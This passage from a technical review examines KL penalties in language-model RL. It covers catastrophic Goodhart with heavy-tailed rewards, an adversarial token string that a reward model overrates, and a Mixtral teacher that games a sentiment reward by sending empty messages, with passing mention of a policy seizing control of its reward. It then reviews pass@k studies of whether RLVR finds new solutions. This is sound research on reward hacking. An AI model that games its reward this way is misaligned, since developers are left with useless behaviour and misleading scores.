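where q is the reference model's probability of scoring above t. As t increases, c/t shrinks and the logarithm grows. For a heavy tail the logarithm grows too slowly to keep up, so the divergence can be made as small as one likes. The table shows the divergence in nats for c = 10 and three kinds of tail.

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | q = 1/t² (heavy) | q = e^(−t) (light) | Normal distribution (light) |
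|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10 | 5 million |

If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence can barely change it, even as the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The earlier formula for the best policy also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because its constant Z, the reference model's average of exp(r/β), is infinite at every β.

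The paper also proves a more hopeful result for light tails. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed with no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero. The paper acknowledges that independence probably fails in practice. It also notes that training may not find the low-divergence policies, and that the problem can't occur when the reward is bounded. The right-or-wrong rewards used in RLVR are bounded.

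Kwa and colleagues then tested two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Samples of this size give little information about responses rarer than one in 30,000, so the researchers also searched directly for token strings that the larger model would overrate.

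The best string found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's ordinary responses. The Llama model gave it a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that used the string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. For this reward model, the KL penalty would have been an effective defense against that kind of attack.

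In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which kept their order but made extreme values far larger. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. That score was much steadier under Rényi divergences of order 2 and above, which penalize large probability ratios more heavily. Zhang and colleagues present this as a stress test, because common reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

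The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed column above, the chi-squared divergence is 100 at both thresholds, so moving to a rarer and higher-scoring exploit no longer reduces the divergence. With a still heavier tail, such as q = 1/t^1.5, such a move would reduce the chi-squared divergence as well.

### An imitator that can't rule things out

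In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) identify a problem that doesn't depend on extreme rewards. Developers may trust the people whose behavior a base model learned to predict, but the penalty measures the policy's distance from the model's predictions, not from those people's behavior. Pretraining keeps KL(people ‖ model) small and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ model) small, but neither limits KL(policy ‖ people).

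Suppose people never take a certain action, and a model of their behavior gives it a probability of 1%. The model's predictions are off by only 0.01 nats. If a policy takes the action half the time, its KL divergence from the model is 1.6 nats, but its divergence from people's actual behavior is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues show that more data may not teach a model that people never take the action, even if the model is an ideal learner. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), Bayes' rule updates the weights, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

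One possible explanation is that people will keep behaving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until some event E first happens, and then do whatever maximizes a utility function U. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't favor either one. The second starts with less weight because its program is longer, though not by much if E and U are simple to describe. A careful imitator must therefore assign some probability to simple behavior that its demonstrators would never show, and RL can amplify that probability.

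Theorem 1 makes this precise. Let ξ be the imitator, and let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. When an unprecedented event E occurs, then for any value v below the highest achievable expected utility, some policy π achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(history))] / log 2

Here d is a constant and ξ(history) is the probability the imitator assigns to everything that has happened so far. With base-2 logarithms, the divisor is 1 and the bound is in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

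The proof pairs every program in the imitator with a modified copy. The copy behaves identically until E, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. If the modification adds Δ bits, each copy has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original, and data from before E can't change that ratio. The copies together therefore hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's prediction, so the policy they switch to is at most Δ bits away from the imitator. This limit covers the policy's whole remaining lifetime, because the Δ bits for the switch are counted only once.

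The bound does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

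The bound may still be large in practice. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. That is a short program, but its length could be large compared with a budget of 10 nats. If all the terms came to 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would reach that total in about 69,000 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues compare KL with total variation distance, which depends on how much probability two policies assign differently. A limit of 0.1 on that distance would let a policy move a tenth of its probability to an action that the reference never takes, whereas any finite KL limit would keep the action impossible. They prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the flawed utility become more likely, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of the people it imitates. They therefore don't conclude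 that KL is the wrong measure.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test the argument on a real network, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model, played the student and served as the reference model. After each of the student's replies, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

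An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. A weak penalty stopped constraining the policy once it found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that strategy also kept the policy from learning. The researchers instead built a policy with a hard limit on its total divergence per conversation, and gradually raised the limit to 10 or 20 nats. They ran the experiment three times at 20 nats and four times at 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward.

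The teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student then tended to reply with empty ones. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for many such rewards. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. This change required too much divergence for the 10-nat policy, which was also less consistently silent.

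Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the conversation contained several empty messages, the base model assigned a higher probability to further empty messages, so sending them added little divergence. Compared with shorter conversations under the same total budget, longer ones had about the same share of empty messages at 10 nats and a higher share at 20. Lower divergence per token didn't mean more normal behavior, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence.

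GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations from the teachers. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with the larger budget, counting the base model's budget as zero.

| Comparison | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

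A policy with a budget of 10 nats can always show a behavior that the reference model shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was farther from the humans in the training data than from the reference model, but this is a guess about the data.

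The experiment shows that RL can push a base model into simple, worse behavior within a small divergence budget. It doesn't establish the whole theory, as its developers acknowledge. Silence was simple, but the experiment doesn't show that high-reward policies are simple in general. No unprecedented event triggered the silence, and the evidence comes from a few runs on one task with a crude reward.

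### Asking for help instead of guessing

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference model instead of a Bayesian one. A Bayesian imitator averages over explanations, so an action remains possible if even one explanation gives it some probability. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation gives it. If three such explanations give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0. Its probabilities may add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

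If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators would. A KL budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the demonstrators. This resembles a support constraint, because an action becomes impossible if any plausible explanation gives it zero probability. The proposal relies on an earlier theorem that requests for help become rare over time.

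Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator or approximate it well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but they hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic. Their remedy would prevent harmful new behavior partly by preventing new behavior in general, and they admit that keeping a system away from radically inhuman behavior could limit superhuman performance.

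### Chi-squared penalties over states

Another response is to keep the reference model and change the divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed this in *Correlated Proxies* before the Mixtral experiment appeared. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with true reward on the base policy's own behavior, and say reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy gets. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times until a policy learns to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway can go faster.

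Let r be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Their main theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation must raise true reward by at least half of one.

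If a policy always shows a behavior that has probability e^(−10) under the base model, its KL divergence from that model is 10 nats, while its χ² divergence is about 22,000. With r = 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any true gain. A chi-squared penalty would therefore discourage an exploit like the teacher's silence much more strongly than a KL penalty would, but it would also discourage equally rare useful behavior.

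Laidlaw and colleagues penalize divergence in states as well as actions because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that saved money by giving slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, but its patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength, where higher is better.

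| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL over actions | Chi-squared over states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The largest improvements came from tasks with many steps. In RLHF with single responses, penalizing states is equivalent to penalizing actions, so only the choice of divergence differs. Chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 there, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. KL did better than chi-squared in the pandemic task, where the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty over states.

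The RLHF row also supports using the ordinary penalty. The policy did slightly better than the base model with the penalty and far worse without it. The penalty in Liu and colleagues' experiment gave no such protection, though the two experiments used different models and rewards. Choosing the best penalty strength also required knowing the true reward, which developers usually don't know. The chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more in practice than its small lead over the ordinary penalty.

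*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that penalties based on either divergence get close to the best true reward only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good enough.

### Are simple exploits cheaper than complex discoveries?

The Mixtral experiment suggests, worryingly, that a KL limit allows simple exploits but hinders complex discoveries. The teacher needed a few unusual choices at the start, after which the silence continued with almost no further ones. A difficult proof might need unusual choices throughout. If it needed twenty, each with a probability of 1% under the reference model, the divergence would be 92 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 4.6, which exceeds a reward of 1 for a correct proof. The penalty for a 10-nat exploit would be 0.5.

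Cohen and colleagues measured an exploit that required little divergence, but none of these studies measured the divergence that a useful discovery requires, so the twenty choices are an assumption. If one unusual idea makes the rest of a proof easy to predict, the proof could require as little divergence as the silence. A proof also requires less divergence if many different routes lead to it.

Some exploits require a large divergence from the reference model. For example, always using the token string that Kwa and colleagues found would take about 1,340 nats. Useful behavior can presumably also stay close to the reference model. A habit such as checking each calculation twice may need only a small change at the start, just as silence did.

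The reward in the Mixtral experiment also made empty replies easy to learn. Every empty reply earned some reward, so the policy could gradually produce more of them. A policy can't learn a proof gradually in this way if only a complete proof earns a reward. A fair test would compare how often the base model produces an exploit and a discovery that earn the same reward on the same task, with the same feedback along the way.

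Theorem 1 applies to any utility function with a short description, and a program that checks proofs can be short, so the theorem doesn't supply the missing half of the asymmetry. A policy that finds very difficult proofs could be about as close to an ideal imitator as one that seizes control of its own reward, since both come from a short program that searches for whatever scores well. Real networks can't carry out such a search. They give little probability to a long derivation they can't work out, whereas sending an empty message requires no skill. If the asymmetry exists, it probably comes from these limits on ability, which would mean that an intricate harmful plan also requires a large divergence.

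## Benchmark tests of whether trained models solve problems the base model cannot

The experiments on bad behavior measured how little drift an exploit needs, but not how much a useful discovery needs. Benchmarks in mathematics and coding test discovery more directly. A program checks the answers, so the reward is fairly reliable, and researchers can count the problems that a model solves only after reinforcement learning. Most counts show more problems lost than gained. The losses also appear in runs without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't be their only cause. Research from 2026 has also found some gains that the losses had obscured.

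### Comparing two models at large k

These tests sample many answers to each problem from the trained model and its base model, then compare their pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model answers correctly, while pass@k with k in the hundreds or thousands measures how many problems it can solve at all, however rarely. If training discovers new solutions, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model as k grows.

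Pass@k is an average over problems, so a model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems and the starting model gets each one right 5% of the time. After training, the model gets eight of them right 90% of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%. But with 32 samples per problem, the starting model solves 81% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 80%. With 256 samples, the starting model solves practically all of them.

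To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one. One correct answer in 256 samples gives a pass@128 of 0.5 and a pass@256 of 1. At the largest k, then, a single correct answer decides whether a problem counts as solved.

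### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on many published models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, each before and after GRPO training. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest, which come from American mathematics competitions.

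The trained models led with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, usually between tens and hundreds of samples. On Minerva, which contains university-level math and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME24, a 30-problem competition exam from 2024, two models known for strong results began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. The same pattern appeared in code generation and in questions about images, where the starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

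In two benchmark comparisons, the trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had not. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In one block of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could distort such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME24 problems that a model sometimes got right without reasoning, which left 18. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these. The base model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. On the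 hardest grade-school problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. These samples are small, but the coding results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, and found that the trained model's responses to two AIME24 problems had low perplexity under the base model. This is weak evidence against discovery, because one decisive step that the base model would almost never take barely changes the average. A single token with a probability of one in a billion raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only about 2%.

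Their experiments on training length are more informative. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. Whether RL appears to narrow the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends on when training stops. Across six RL algorithms, pass@256 on this test ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, so several matched or slightly exceeded the base model's coverage.

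None of these runs used a KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly at large k, but the trained model still fell behind the base model. It also fell behind when they raised its sampling temperature to make its outputs as varied as the base model's.

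The test can detect an expansion. A model of the same size trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k.

### Why the best penalized policy would lose nothing

The losses would be surprising if training reached the best policy under a KL penalty. With right-or-wrong rewards, that policy multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, which is at least one. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k therefore can't fall on any problem at any k. The exact support stays the same, while the effective support can only gain problems, each entering when its correct responses pass the threshold.

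Trained models fail on some problems that the base model can solve. The objective defined by the penalty does not require these losses, so the cause must lie in how training proceeds. Training works from a handful of samples, and every update changes weights that the model also uses for other problems. The penalty can influence this process.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared the models question by question, because an overall score can hide which problems a model solves. They counted a question as solved if at least one sample passed the check, then sorted the questions by whether both models solved them, only the trained model did (gains), only the starting model did (losses), or neither did. They drew thousands of samples per question for most comparisons and 256 for OLMo 2.

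The counts in the table are theirs. The loss percentages are shares of the questions the starting model had solved, and the gain percentages are shares of the questions it had not solved.

| Trained model | Lost | Gained | Lost, as share of solved | Gained, as share of unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 163 | 36 | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 175 | 48 | 6.8% | 5.7% |
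| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 56 | 28 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 86 | 26 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 23 | 8 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 23 | 16 | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 104 | 83 | 12.0% | 12.2% |

After training, every model lost more solved questions than it gained, which Wu and colleagues describe as an invisible leash. But the starting models had already solved most of the questions, so there were more to lose than to gain. Five of the seven models gained a larger share of the unsolved questions than they lost of the solved ones. The net loss therefore reflects the choice of benchmark as much as the ability of RL to find new solutions.

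Some of the changes in both directions are due to chance. If a model answers a question correctly once in 5,000 attempts on average, 4,096 samples will include at least one success about 56% of the time. Two such tests of the same model, with no training in between, would give different results for that question almost half the time.

Guessing also becomes a serious problem at these sample sizes. On AIME24, the starting model of ProRL solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 samples and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. With 8,192 blind guesses, the chance of hitting any particular answer is above 99.9%. Training also made the model's final answers much less varied, with their entropy over 32 samples per AIME24 problem falling from 2.15 to 1.24. A model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer makes fewer lucky guesses, which may explain part of the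 apparent loss. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can change the counts when there are many samples.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems did better than RL when models were given many samples per problem. With 256 samples, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way solved 28 Minerva problems that it couldn't solve before training and lost 18 that it could, while RL gained 12 and lost 34. RL was still more accurate on the first attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%. Like DeepSeek-R1's student, the supervised model could solve more problems after training, so a fixed limit in the network is unlikely to explain RL's losses.

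### The tasks on which ProRL moved the boundary

ProRL is the best-known counterexample to the view that RL only makes existing successes more reliable. The 2025 paper argues from its results that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. The experiment started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and trained it with GRPO for an unusually long time. The training changed clipping and sampling, and used a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model. These resets loosen the penalty, as calculated earlier.

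Four of ProRL's developers later tested it with Wu. For the puzzles, they focused on Reasoning Gym tasks that ProRL's developers had identified as hard for the starting model. Reasoning Gym is a collection of automatically generated problems. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and within the largest number of attempts sampled.

| Task | Start, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest k | Start, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
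|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice problems | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Hard graph coloring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| One-row pattern puzzles | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Box-moving plans | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The starting model eventually caught up with ProRL on nine tasks, including the first two in the table. It had not caught up on three others by the last measurement, and it overtook ProRL on another three, including leg counting.

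The dice problems show how much the result depends on k, the number of samples. At 1,024 samples, the starting model had solved 48% of the problems and ProRL had solved all of them, so a test that stopped there would have counted about half the problems as discoveries. At 8,192 samples, the starting model had solved them all too. The same may happen with the 20-vertex graphs, because the starting model's score rose from 41% at 1,024 samples to 90% at 4,096. The box-moving result seems less likely to change with more samples, because doubling them from 8,192 to 16,384 raised the starting model's score by only 1.3 points and left it almost 15 points behind ProRL.

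Training can matter a great deal even where the starting model catches up. Users rarely draw thousands of answers to an ordinary question, so most would never see a solution that appears once in 2,000 attempts. Making that solution certain takes a KL divergence of ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, which a penalty of ordinary strength allows. ProRL therefore shows that a run with a KL penalty and resets can make some very rare solutions routine. It doesn't show whether the resets were necessary, because it tests the whole recipe together.

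### Gains beneath the losses

A model's pass@k can fall during training even if it learns to solve new problems, because it may lose the ability to solve others. Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these gains from the losses in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, for 20 epochs (passes) through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

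Over the last three-quarters of the run, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, the model's reliability on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, barely improved, as average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%. Its coverage, measured by average pass@256, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yuan and colleagues explain this with the formula for pass@k. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance that 256 samples would all fail is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 noticeably, but it still concentrates the policy on the solutions it already produces most often. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16% to 64% during the run, so most of the later training went to problems the model already solved almost every time.

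Three benchmarks contained 265 problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of them within 256 samples, and after 20 epochs it solved 38. Together, the six checkpoints tested solved 134 of the 265. By epoch 20, the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve.

Many of the 70 gains at epoch 2 rest on a single correct answer, which is weak evidence because a model whose success rate hasn't changed is as likely to produce one correct answer in the second batch of samples as in the first. Twenty-seven of the problems had at least two correct answers, and three had at least five. A problem with an unchanged success rate has at most about a 0.9% chance of going from no correct answers to five or more, so a hundred borderline problems would produce roughly one such case. Three cases suggest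 a real gain but don't establish that it is large.

The evidence for losses is stronger. By epoch 20, the model no longer solved 32 problems that the starting model had answered correctly at least five times, and it had correctly answered only three newly solved problems at least five times. Chance alone would have produced about as many gains as losses of this size.

Verma (2026) titles one chapter of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", and the book's runs lost about three points of coverage at 64 attempts. Small benchmarks can't settle differences this small. On a 30-problem exam, three points is about one problem, and a fresh set of samples could easily reverse the difference.

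### Training only on hard problems

A more direct test is to change which problems the model trains on. When Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's score on both hard benchmarks they report. When they trained only on problems with more successes, pass@256 tended to fall, and it fell further as successes increased.

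A base model that fails a problem in all eight rollouts may still be able to solve it. If its pass@256 on that problem is 99%, it will produce no correct answer in eight rollouts 87% of the time. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it could never have solved before, and some of it probably came from making rare solutions more common.

The full method gives the most weight to problems with no successes, some to those with one to three, and none to the rest. Its pass@256 was 96.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems similar to the training data, against 96.2% for the starting model. Both scored 78.5% on OlympiadBench, and on Minerva the method scored 81.1% against 80.9%. On these three benchmarks, the method mainly prevented losses. On the 2025 AIME exam, it solved 19 problems (63.3%) against the starting model's 16 (53.3%). The results come from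 one training run per method.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. They removed the training problems still unsolved after an initial run, sorted the rest by difficulty and trained separate models on different groups for 512 steps. The table gives pass@128.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
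|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on hard problems kept nearly all of the starting model's coverage and added a little on two benchmarks, while training on easy problems reduced coverage on all three. The gains are about one point or less, so they could be noise, but the difference between hard and easy training is larger, and coverage was higher after hard training on every benchmark.

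Nguyen and colleagues then extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps. Overall pass@128 fell because the model lost the ability to solve easier problems, but pass@128 kept rising on the problems that the starting model had never solved. Resampling could explain a single jump from zero on those problems, but not a steady rise during training.

They think this explains why ProRL expanded its coverage on some unfamiliar puzzles while mathematics runs usually shrink it. A starting model that rarely solves a puzzle has little to forget, so the gains outweigh the losses. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, the starting model already solves most problems, so the losses from forgetting usually outweigh the gains. This explanation fits the table of gains and losses above, except for leg counting, where the starting model also did poorly.

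### How training on failures can reach an answer nobody sampled

Training on failures can produce gains even though a model can't reinforce a correct answer it has never produced. In standard GRPO, a group of eight failures contributes no reward signal, because the method subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's identical reward, leaving zero. Yuan and colleagues instead keep a reward of −1 for each failure. The update then lowers the probability of the failed responses, which raises the total probability of all other responses because probabilities must sum to one.

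If the model had a separate adjustable number for each response, this would help very little. Lowering one response's probability would raise the numbers for the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The most common wrong answers would gain most, and a one-in-a-billion correct answer would gain almost nothing.

A language model's responses share parts, such as the method they begin with, so training on one response also changes the probability of others. Suppose that 99% of a model's attempts at a problem begin with method A, which always fails, and 1% begin with method B, which succeeds half the time. Correct answers then make up 0.5% of all responses, and 92% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no attempt at method B. If the penalty for eight failures with method A lowers its probability from 99% to 95%, method B rises to 5% and correct answers rise fivefold to 2.5%,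 even though none of the eight rollouts used method B. If many other bad methods were available, most of the freed probability would go to them, so penalizing failures is an unreliable way to search.

Learning can also spread from one problem to another. For a small update, the change in the model's output on an example x′ after training on x is roughly

learning rate × k(x, x′) × training signal on x

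where k(x, x′) measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. (Formally, it is the inner product of their gradients.) An argument that treats every response separately sets k to zero whenever x and x′ differ. Foster and colleagues' lower bound on sampling relies on a similar worst case, in which the failed responses carry no information about the good one.

This approximation describes RL-trained models surprisingly well. Nguyen and colleagues replaced four of them with versions that kept only the first-order effect of the weight changes. The KL divergence between each trained model and its simplified version was between 0.04 and 0.13, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The approximation began to lose accuracy when the team trained on hard problems for much longer.

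The spread can also do harm. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) considers problems that the base model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no success, so the problem rarely provides a training signal of its own. Updates on easier problems keep changing the shared weights, and may make the rare solution even less likely before the model samples it. This would explain how a run without a penalty loses the ability to solve problems that the best penalized policy would still solve.

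As a remedy, Zhou applies a KL penalty only to problems on which the base model fails all eight attempts, and trains as usual on the others. Yuan and colleagues' method does almost the reverse, putting most of its training effort into problems the base model fails all eight times. Zhou reports a pass@256 of 73.0% with the selective penalty, compared with 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO.

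Those measurements have problems, though. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones but only 201 among all problems, and these counts can't both be right if the first group is part of the second. The scores for the base model and one of the three GRPO runs also match Yue and colleagues' published figures to the decimal at k = 1 and k = 256 on both benchmarks, although Zhou presents the GRPO scores as measurements from new runs. The account of how rare solutions disappear is plausible without these numbers, but the case for the remedy depends on them.

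## Experiments on tasks built so that the solution is new

Most developers don't publish all of their base models' training data, so benchmark studies have to infer from samples whether a solution is new. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing the functions, the programming language or the whole pretraining corpus, so they know what the model had not seen when RL began. After RL, models in several of these experiments could solve problems well beyond their earlier ability, mostly by combining steps they could already perform. The most striking results come from runs without a KL penalty, so it takes a calculation to tell whether a penalty would have prevented them.

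### Composing functions learned separately

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names. For instance, func_16 removes repeated neighboring letters. The model first worked out outputs while shown the definitions. The researchers kept the correct worked solutions, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on the resulting text, so that it had to remember what each function did. Every problem at this stage used a single function.

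RL then trained the model on nested pairs of functions, such as func_2 applied to the output of func_16, and rewarded only the correct final string. The test problems were built from functions that the model had learned in the first stage but that were not used in RL. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although RL had never used more than two. When RL used only single functions, accuracy reached about 90% on single functions but stayed near zero on three or more nested functions.

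As a supervised control, Yuan and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to the same two-function problems and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. This model reached 15% on two-function problems, compared with 64% for RL, and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems. Correct examples alone were evidently not enough. RL also lowers the probability of failed answers and updates the model far more often, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a study of symbol rewriting with a known pretraining distribution, reports a similar contrast with a supervised method that improved early and then leveled off.

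The gap between the trained and starting models also widened with more samples, unlike on most standard benchmarks. On problems with five nested functions, it grew from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. There were 256 problems at each depth, so a 25-point gap is a net gain of about 64 problems. The answers are strings, which are much harder to guess than whole numbers below 1,000.

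However, the skill may not be entirely new. Before RL, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting. Llama was presumably pretrained on a lot of code with nested function calls, and the first stage then trained it on about 116,000 single-function examples. RL may partly have restored a tendency to compose functions that this narrow training suppressed. Whether new or restored, the tendency transferred to another task. RL on strings raised accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had learned the basic arithmetic skills for Countdown, while a model without those skills failed completely.

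These runs used a KL coefficient of zero. But by the earlier odds formula, a penalty of β = 0.1 would still let an answer that starts at 1% probability rise to 99.5%, if it earned a reward of 1 and every other answer earned 0. A penalty that strong would not have ruled out the average four-function gain.

### How short chains make long ones reachable

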